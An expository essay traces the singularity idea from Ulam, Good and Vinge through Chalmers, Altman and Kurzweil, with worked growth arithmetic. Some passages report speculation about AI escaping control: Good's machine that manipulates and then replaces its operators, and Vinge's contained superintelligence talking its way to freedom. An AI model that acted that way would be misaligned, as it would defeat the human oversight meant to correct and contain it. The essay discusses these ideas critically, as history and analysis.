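# The singularity as a technological event, and the critics of that framing

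## What the singularity is, and what it means to call it a technological event

The technological singularity, or simply the singularity, is a predicted change after which present ways of forecasting human affairs would no longer work. In most versions, artificial intelligence causes it. Machines learn to design better machines, and progress speeds up until people can no longer follow it or see where it leads. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described this process in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and predicted when it would happen. Many critics doubt that it can happen, or that it can happen soon. Others think the change is a long social one that may have partly happened already, and that believers are wrong to expect it to come with the arrival of a machine.

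### Where the word comes from

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

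A good deal of later writing rests on that one sentence. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and no direct quotation, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. Weiss and Lindop (2025), in *Leviathan meets the singularity*, credit von Neumann with coining it, though Ulam did not claim this. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the memoir "in haste".

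The preceding sentence in the memoir is about von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science. The passage does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. Vinge (1993) noticed this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function ceases to be well behaved. The simplest case is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any neighbourhood, however small, rather than heading steadily for infinity. It is unclear whether Ulam meant the technical sense. If he did, the image suits unpredictability better than fast growth. A page later, Ulam wrote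 that von Neumann forecast events from his knowledge of history by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's method of extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. Singularities are the obstacles to that method. Von Neumann's political forecasts had a mixed record. Ulam found those he made before and during the Second World War amazingly correct, but von Neumann then expected another calamity almost at once, and it did not come.

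The more familiar kind of singularity comes from physics. At the centre of a black hole, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite in theory, and so lose their meaning. The event horizon, a boundary around the centre that light cannot cross outwards, hides whatever happens inside. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think-tank, traces the technological term to black holes rather than mathematics. That may be true of later writers, but it is hard to believe of Ulam, a mathematician who was writing about another mathematician for their colleagues in the field, some years before physicists adopted the name "black hole".

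The centre and the horizon of a black hole make different metaphors. Quantities become infinite at the centre, while the horizon is a boundary past which an outside observer cannot see, and nothing there need be infinite. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out, in remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that someone falling into a black hole would cross the horizon without noticing any change. By that analogy, people might cross the threshold of the singularity without noticing. Weiss and Lindop, who write about government, prefer to compare the singularity to the sound barrier. Air behaves differently at that speed, and aircraft need new shapes, such as swept wings. This is a much milder image, because engineers learned to build those wings.

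### Three meanings now in use

"Singularity" often means an intelligence explosion, Good's hypothesis that machines which design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. It can also mean accelerating technical progress in general, whether or not intelligent machines drive it, or a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The Oman Observer's *The singularity and our institutions* (2026) gives a version of this last meaning, in which progress moves faster than human institutions can predict or absorb. On that definition, the horizon depends on the speed of the institutions as much as on the speed of the machines, so slower governments would reach it sooner.

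These ideas don't always go together. An intelligence explosion would bring acceleration, at least in the design of machines, but human engineers with steadily better tools could produce acceleration without an explosion. Prediction could fail without either, as it would after a large nuclear war. Acceleration and the horizon are even in some tension. Vinge based his forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware. A steady curve is about the best forecasting tool there is, so anyone who uses it to date the singularity needs to explain why it would stop working afterwards.

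The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts accelerating change and the prospect of superhuman minds, but rejects the idea of a break in history. He measures galaxies, living things and machines on a single scale, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. As Eden recounts, Chaisson finds acceleration on this scale throughout cosmic history and expects minds beyond the human kind as the next step, but he thinks this step need be no more important than the earlier appearances of complex systems. Eden, who holds that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, treats this as a powerful counterargument. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and acceleration without it would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

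### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" is itself ambiguous, and here the mathematics matters, because only some kinds of accelerating growth have a singularity in them.

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. Something that doubles every ten years is four times its starting size after 20 years and eight times after 30. Its growth rate is proportional to its size (dx/dt = kx). It gets very large, but it is finite on every date. No year on the curve is special, and the "knee" where it seems to turn upwards moves when the scale of the axes changes.

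In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last. This happens when growth per year is proportional to the square of the size (dx/dt = kx²). Once the quantity has doubled, it grows four times as fast but has only twice as much to add to double again, so the next doubling takes half the time. Technology might grow this way if each doubling of it both doubled the number of researchers and made each of them twice as productive, because research output would then go up fourfold.

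Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 years.

The sum never passes 20 because the time left after each doubling equals the time that doubling took. After the first doubling, 10 years are left, and after the second, 5. If the size starts at 1, it is 20/(20 − t) after t years. This function has the same form as 1/x, but it is undefined at year 20 instead of at x = 0.

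| Doublings | Size (start = 1) | Years needed, exponential | Years needed, hyperbolic | Time left until year 20, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 years |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 15 | 5 years |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 17.5 | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 19.4 | 7.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 | 7 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 200 | 19.99998 | 10 minutes |

No physical quantity can follow this curve all the way to year 20. It would have to double infinitely many times and become infinitely large, but any real stock of computers, energy or goods depends on finite matter and power. There would also be too little time for each doubling. The thirty-first would last about a third of a second, and the fifty-sixth would be over before light could cross a room. At some point before year 20, a limit takes hold and growth falls below the curve. The infinite point is where the equation fails,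 much as the infinities at the centre of a black hole mark the limits of the physical theory.

These grounds are not enough to dismiss the singularity. A hyperbolic curve that broke down after ten doublings would still have multiplied its quantity a thousandfold in under 20 years, with half of the increase in the final week. Believers need only a long enough stretch of this steep growth. The useful dispute is over whether any real process grows this way, and how soon that growth slows. Exponential growth supports their case less because it doesn't single out a date. Anyone who predicts a date from it must choose a separate threshold, such as a computer matching a human brain.

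### The three claims of the technological-event framing

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI companies, objected in 2026 that the chief executives who announce the singularity have not defined their terms, as The Week reported. The complaint is fair, and it applies to some of the critics too. What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil broadly share is a way of framing the change as a technological event, and it consists of three claims:

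- The cause is a technology.
- The change has a threshold that can be dated, at least roughly.
- Society reacts to the change and does not produce it.

Each of these three claims can be false while the others are true. The claim about cause would fail if the same machines led to very different results under different laws and owners. The claim about a threshold would be doubtful if the relevant measures kept rising smoothly. A pace of change that depends on budgets, regulation and habit would be evidence against the claim that society only reacts.

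Vinge makes all three claims within a few pages. He calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by technology the "precise cause" of the change, and writes that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thinks that progress towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His reason for this last claim is a little awkward for the framing, because it depends on rivalry between people. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he argues, so a ban would only let someone else get there first. He relies on society to explain what drives the technology, then leaves it out of the rest of his account. He partly concedes this when he adds that humans are the initiators and are free to set the starting conditions.

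Ulam's sentence, which people cite as the origin of the idea of a technological singularity, does much worse on the same test and is hardly an example of the technological-event framing. It mentions changes in the mode of life alongside technology, gives no date, and does not specify which causes which.

### Altman's gradual version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has brought the word back into the news. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of 10 June, Altman (2025) declared that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He also writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit", as wonders become routine and people then expect them as a minimum. Progress, he says, looks vertical to someone facing forwards and flat to someone looking back, but "it's one smooth curve". This accurately describes exponential growth, but it is hard to reconcile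 with his opening line, because an exponential curve has no point of no return.

His mechanism is closer to Good's. Scientists use AI to speed up AI research, and if they could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the nature of progress would change. He calls the present state a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's output makes the next system better at improving AI. He grants that this is different from a system rewriting its own code without human involvement. He also expects investment to lead to more investment, and robots eventually to build more robots.

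So Altman asserts that the cause is technological but leaves the threshold vague. In his essay, society mostly adapts. Whole classes of jobs go away, but people find new things to do, and in the 2030s they still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wants society to set broad bounds on how people use the systems. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), thanks Altman for the essay but accuses him of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not.

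In 2026 Altman moved from talking about the takeoff to talking about the singularity itself. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he told the podcaster Ti Morse in an episode of 25 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said it was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", and he expected it to be hugely positive. ABC News described the milestone as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, a much more precise definition than the words it quoted. A Chinese summary of the same interview, 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, has him describing a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point, but also a decisive period in which the curve could go in very different directions. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, likewise took him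 to mean something other than the sudden break of science fiction. "In the singularity" therefore seems to mean being inside a period, a claim that nobody could check against a specific date.

Other remarks he made that summer bear on the framing more than the headline did. He told Morse that as a child he used to argue about which technology had mattered most in the industrial revolution. In the edited transcript that 茄子 published, he now chooses the joint-stock company, a legal form that let strangers pool money for uncertain projects. He also admitted in an interview of 23 August that he had misjudged the pace of change, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry. Three years later he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. He had OpenAI's coding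 agent, Codex, but still clicked through his email and copied and pasted as he had for twenty years. If habits and company procedures set the pace to that extent, society shapes the change as well as reacting to it.

By the end of November, Altman was arguing for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. He proposed them in an essay published with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the company itself, as the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should make the same commitment. Vinge had thought such restraint hopeless because competitors would not observe it. The essay addresses this problem by calling for shared standards, so that the more cautious laboratories do not fall behind.

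## Good and Vinge on machines that design better machines

The idea of the loop that Altman describes, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is more than sixty years old. I. J. Good proposed it after working during the war as a statistician with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where Britain used early computers to break German codes. The filmmaker Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men already talked there about intelligent machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, dates Good's first version of the loop to a 1959 paper on perceptrons, which were simple neural networks. Good wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could put it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow.

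Von Neumann had come close to this ten years earlier. In a 1949 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, each can build a machine more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive. He was talking about complexity, not intelligence, but the lecture is much closer to describing a runaway process in machines than the sentence Ulam remembered.

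### From a lizard to Newton

Good gave the fullest early account in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short chapter in a book of speculations he edited in 1962. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the difficulty should lie well below the human level. The main problem was therefore to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense. A small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant faster than any science ever had.

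He measures engineering difficulty by evolutionary time, which is a rough measure because natural selection was not directed at producing mathematicians. The last step is easier to believe. Newton had a human brain, so whatever separated him from other people cannot have needed much extra material.

Good didn't expect programming alone to be enough. The machine might need partly random networks like those of the brain, and its teachers would train it much as parents train a baby, with demonstrations, rewards and penalties, and later with talk. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

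Good also suggested that several machines could link up and act as one. Human committees, he noted, have to communicate "via the slow medium of speech", while machines would work out a faster method, probably with a hierarchy. If the connection were tight enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Good wanted there to be only one such oracle eventually, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines could meet at a summit conference and would presumably decide to merge.

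In a note at the back of the essay, however, Good suggested that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can be too large. That would explain why genius and madness go together, and why people in general are not much cleverer. He preferred other explanations, which were that geniuses and madmen often had bad childhoods, that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and that a bigger head would make people top-heavy. Skulls and spines do not constrain a machine, but if coordination is the limit, a machine that grows larger will have the same trouble as a growing firm or country.

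Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He estimated a high cost because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He then wondered if his estimate was too high, since electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

If he was wrong and machine intelligence had a ceiling, he wrote, people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. They would still transform research and trade, but any explosion in science would have to come from specially bred men and women of genius. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses went to work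 on it.

A bracketed editorial note at the end of the chapter disagrees, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Its example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection that more intelligence need not mean proportionately faster discovery doesn't depend on it.

### The last invention

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form in which people now quote it. It has four steps:

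1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion.

The definition guarantees that such a machine would be a better designer than its makers, but not that an explosion would follow. If people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a second machine that improves on it. To continue the progress with a third, the second machine must be a better designer than the first by a large enough margin, and the same must hold at every later stage. Good writes that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but in the famous passage he gives no reason why the improvements should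 not get smaller and smaller.

The definition also assumes that somebody has built the first ultraintelligent machine. Good addressed this in a reply to the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, which Barrat quotes. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

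Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that writers often leave out this proviso. It changes the claim considerably, because people would have to ask the machine how to control it, and its answer would be useful only if it was already on their side. Good had not solved this problem by 1970, when he explained why being ready to switch off the power would not be enough. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

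Good's paper also argued for building the machine it forecast. Its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this with the dangers of the Cold War, which is consistent with the timing. According to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good first gave the material as a talk in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. He thought the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those caused by "microbes and men".

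Good later took the sentence back. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, he wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He believed that people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he thought of humanity as lemmings. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's former assistant gave him.

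Good therefore accepted two parts of the technological-event framing, that a machine is the cause and that building it is the threshold. He dated the threshold to 1978 in the first essay, but in 1965 he more cautiously called it "more probable than not" that the machine would be built before the end of the century. He changed his mind about whether society merely reacts. In the 1960s he wrote as if people had a choice and ought to make it quickly, but by 1998 he thought rivalry between countries had taken the choice away.

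### Vinge's four routes

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling" at the singularity. The essay that made the idea widely known came ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it Vinge quotes Good's argument, including the proviso, and says that Good described the runaway process but not its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

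He also widened the argument. For Good the explosion began with a machine, or failing that with breeding. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
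- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge thought this variety was a reason for confidence, because if one route failed, the others would remain open. But the routes are not fully independent, since all except the biological one depend largely on better hardware. His window of 2005 to 2030 came mostly from the hardware trend. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before there was hardware as powerful as a brain. He also thought the software would probably be tricky and take many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. The trend therefore gives an earliest plausible date, and the delay after that depends on the software, for which Vinge had no similar trend.

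Vinge explained why progress should then speed up by comparing the change to the rise of humans. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a species can test something only by living or dying by it. People can try things out in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran the same mental experiments at much higher speeds to bring a similar change, making the new era as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

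Vinge's comparison with humans and other animals explains how a new method of search can speed up progress, and it gives one real case. It is less useful for estimating how long the change takes. Vinge wrote that the event would probably be faster than any previous technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were just adjusting some parameters. When he asked what would happen a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, he admitted that he had only the analogy to go on, in which humans took much longer than a month to take over from other animals.

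Vinge had little hope that superhuman machines could be contained. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them and examining their output before anyone used it. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Two years for the prisoner would be about a minute for the masters, and over years of thought the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called a mind that is human but very fast weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, sped up and given a thousand years of dog life, would probably not arrive at any human insight, and that people might be similarly limited compared with a strongly superhuman mind.

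Vinge thought that building rules into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He made the same argument against legal bans. It is strongest where the owner of an unsafe machine can use the advantage it provides. A machine that its owner cannot control may be of little use, and a government that understood this would have its own reason to hold back. Vinge does not discuss that possibility, although he assumes governments are in deadly fear.

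### Networks and teams

Vinge wrote almost as much about what he called intelligence amplification as about AI. He thought amplification was probably the easier route to superhuman ability, because it starts with people, in whom the hardest problems are already solved. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

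Vinge's proposals were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to encourage research on such teams just as admitting computers had encouraged AI. Decision-support programs should take guidance from their users as well as give it. Office networks should help groups work better than their members could alone, perhaps with something like rules of order for a "combination organism". He meant this for project teams, and remarked in passing that in politics the same automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of everything on the list and might bring on the singularity first. Its discussion groups already worked as a "group mind" for the people who kept computer systems running.

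These routes fit the technological-event framing poorly. The users are part of the thing that becomes superhuman, so it is odd to describe society as reacting from outside. The habits and rules by which people work together are also a cause, along with technology, and this is the basis for the comparison with firms and bureaucracies. The worst problem is the threshold. Vinge says that every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense already an increase over natural intelligence, and that most developers of such tools don't notice. If a scholar with a workstation exceeds every test score, the threshold had already been crossed by that measure when Vinge wrote. He can restore a datable event only by supposing that the network will at some point wake up, and he offers no test for when it has.

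By 2005 Vinge was openly less sure that the singularity would happen at a clear moment. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) contrasted a hard takeoff with a soft one, in which the transition takes years and people may still argue over when it began and ended. A soft takeoff would still have a technological cause, but it would be much harder to date.

Vinge did not think amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplification would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

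### The signs that it will not happen

Vinge also asked what people should expect to see if no singularity was coming. Estimates of the brain's computing power varied enormously. At an August 1992 workshop organised by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most expected hardware as powerful as a brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, a thousandfold gap would close in about 20 years, but a gap of ten billion would take about 66 years, until around 2058.

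If that minority was right, or if the philosophers who denied that machines can think were, Vinge expected hardware curves to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next generation. People would have very powerful hardware, and signal processing good enough to make digital devices seem analog, but nothing would wake up. The period would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. The levelling off is useful as a prediction because people can check it, but it is less useful as a test of the whole theory, since curves could keep rising without any runaway.

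In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. If it did not happen, he said, one plausible explanation was that nobody had ever worked out how to write the software. Projects that tried to use the growing power of hardware would fail in increasingly spectacular ways, some so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. A bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system, for example, could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers unable to exploit advanced hardware would want less of it, and manufacturers would slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would then fail before reaching any physical limit. Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined old computer enthusiasts in care homes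 in 2040, asking where the singularity was.

In Vinge's 1993 scenario for a singularity that never arrives, hardware progress slows because engineers cannot design the next chip, while in his 2007 version it slows because nobody wants to buy it. The later version concedes something to the social critics, because it implies that the steady progress from which Vinge had dated the singularity always depended on both silicon and customers who expected to get something for their money.

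He then sketched three long futures without a singularity. One was a return to the Cold War's nuclear standoff, worsened by environmental stress. Another was a golden age, with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation would repeatedly collapse and recover, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. He said humanity knows almost nothing about such cycles because it has only one history to learn from. He therefore wanted cheaper access to space and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would spread the risk and in time give people other histories to compare.

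### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then goes:

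1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Soon after AI exists, so will AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, so will AI++.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Each line of the argument has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. A critical account of one of Chalmers's talks, on the website of the futurist think-tank IEET, took the phrase to mean anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument nearly empty. It also complained that he would not define his terms. The published paper answers both complaints. If more intelligent machines turn out to be no better at designing machines, a premise is false, but this does not count as a defeater because the machines never had the ability.

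Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he gave it better than even odds of arriving before 2100.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. One is that if the brain is a machine and people learn to simulate it closely enough, the simulation will behave as intelligently as a person. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a simulation might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that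 acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He grants that every method of building AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the AI is made. Programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved further, so an AI made with them should soon lead to AI+. Human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is a more serious exception because, past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Getting to AI+ would then need some other method, though fast emulations might help to find one.

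Most of the weight rests on the step from AI+ to AI++. It needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. His own example of how it could fail is a 10% gain that leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The difference is very large after a few generations, taking human intelligence as 1:

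| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.210 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.331 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.611 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.594 | 1.213 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.214 |

With steady gains, the machines pass a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative figure for superintelligence, in the 49th generation. If each gain is half the previous one, they never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Every machine in both columns is more intelligent than the one that built it, so Good's observation that better designers make better machines holds in both, but only the steady gains produce an explosion.

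Chalmers thinks the thesis has some plausibility. He argues that a 10% gain might well lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and that even between people, small differences in ability seem to matter a great deal. His example is Turing, who helped to give the world the computer when an average person would not have. But Turing worked among other mathematicians and engineers, on problems they had prepared, so the computer is a poor measure of the gap between his brain and an average one. Chalmers also notes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails, so he has to restrict the argument to measures that match ordinary intuitions about what counts as much more intelligent. Whether automated research keeps up its returns is an empirical question, and in 2010 there was hardly any evidence on it.

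If machines design the processors they run on, and each doubling of speed takes two years of their working time, then each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last. This is hyperbolic growth again, and speed would become infinite after four years if the same physical limits didn't prevent it. But a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent, as Vinge's example of the dog illustrates. Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion and uses "singularity" for the latter, though he expects a big increase in speed to produce at least some of the same effects.

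He also shows that the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, since better programmers can make still better programmers. Increases in that ability must also lead to increases in others that people care about. He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness or wisdom. An explosion in programming alone would be a smaller event than the one Good had in mind.

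Chalmers thought that, within the machines themselves, diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle to a singularity, but that motives were the most likely reason one might not happen. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might stop them. An AI+ might also conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests, like Good's selfish machine.

This makes Chalmers a less committed supporter of the technological-event framing than Good or Vinge. He agrees that the cause is a technology, since his whole argument depends on what machines can design. But his thresholds are definitions, not dates, and he allows that there may be no sharp border between AI and AI+. He also thinks human decisions are among the most likely things to stop the process, so he does not hold that society merely reacts. When he raised the question of prevention with cadets and staff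 at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop AI+, since that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge concluded from the same reasoning that prevention was futile, while Chalmers concluded only that it might not last.

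## Kurzweil's dates and the curves behind them

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that read text and recognise speech, derived exact dates from the hardware trends that Chalmers distrusted. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges exchanging text messages with it could not tell it from a person. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he dated the singularity to 2045, and he has kept to both dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his forecasts, describes him as claiming that the singularity is inevitable, not just likely.

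### Why computing keeps getting cheaper

To support his dates, Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people use the products of one stage of technology to create the next, so each stage tends to arrive sooner than the last. He gives the computer as an example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used workstations that worked out many details of the next design. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on computing as it becomes better value, which speeds up progress further.

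Kurzweil thinks that biological evolution works the same way and that technology continues it, but his best evidence comes from computers. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

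Moore's law covers only the last part of that record. Before integrated circuits there were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil calls each of these a paradigm, and each follows an S-curve in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as engineers exhaust the method. Another paradigm then takes over, and the S-curves joined end to end make one long exponential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

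He also offers a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, more computation goes into research every year, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The solution he prints for this case is wrong because it simplifies to an exponential of t², but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.

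Like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the second equation assumes that a given amount of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know, so discoveries never get harder. The model's double exponential also requires spending to keep growing, which is up to firms and governments.

### From a curve to 2029

For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His curve for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

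log₁₀(calculations per second) = 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11,

where x is the number of centuries since 1900. The logarithm of 2 × 10¹⁶ is 16.3, so 3.4ˣ must be 4.55. That makes x equal to 1.238, or late 2023, in agreement with the year he gives.

If the brain does a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, the logarithm goes up by 3, to 19.3, so 3.4ˣ must be 5.05, and x is 1.323. The date moves to early 2032, a delay of eight and a half years. Kurzweil similarly said in the 2005 book that a thousandfold error would delay the singularity itself by about eight years, and a billionfold error by about 21.

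The delay is short because a thousandfold increase is only ten doublings. The same arithmetic makes the date very sensitive to how long a doubling takes. The table starts from 2001, when $1,000 bought about 4.5 billion calculations per second on Kurzweil's curve, 22 doublings short of a brain's capacity.

| Time for computing per dollar to double | $1,000 buys a brain | The same, if a brain needs 1,000 times more |
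|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as on Kurzweil's curve | 2023 | 2032 |
| 12 months | 2023 | 2033 |
| 16 months | 2030 | 2043 |
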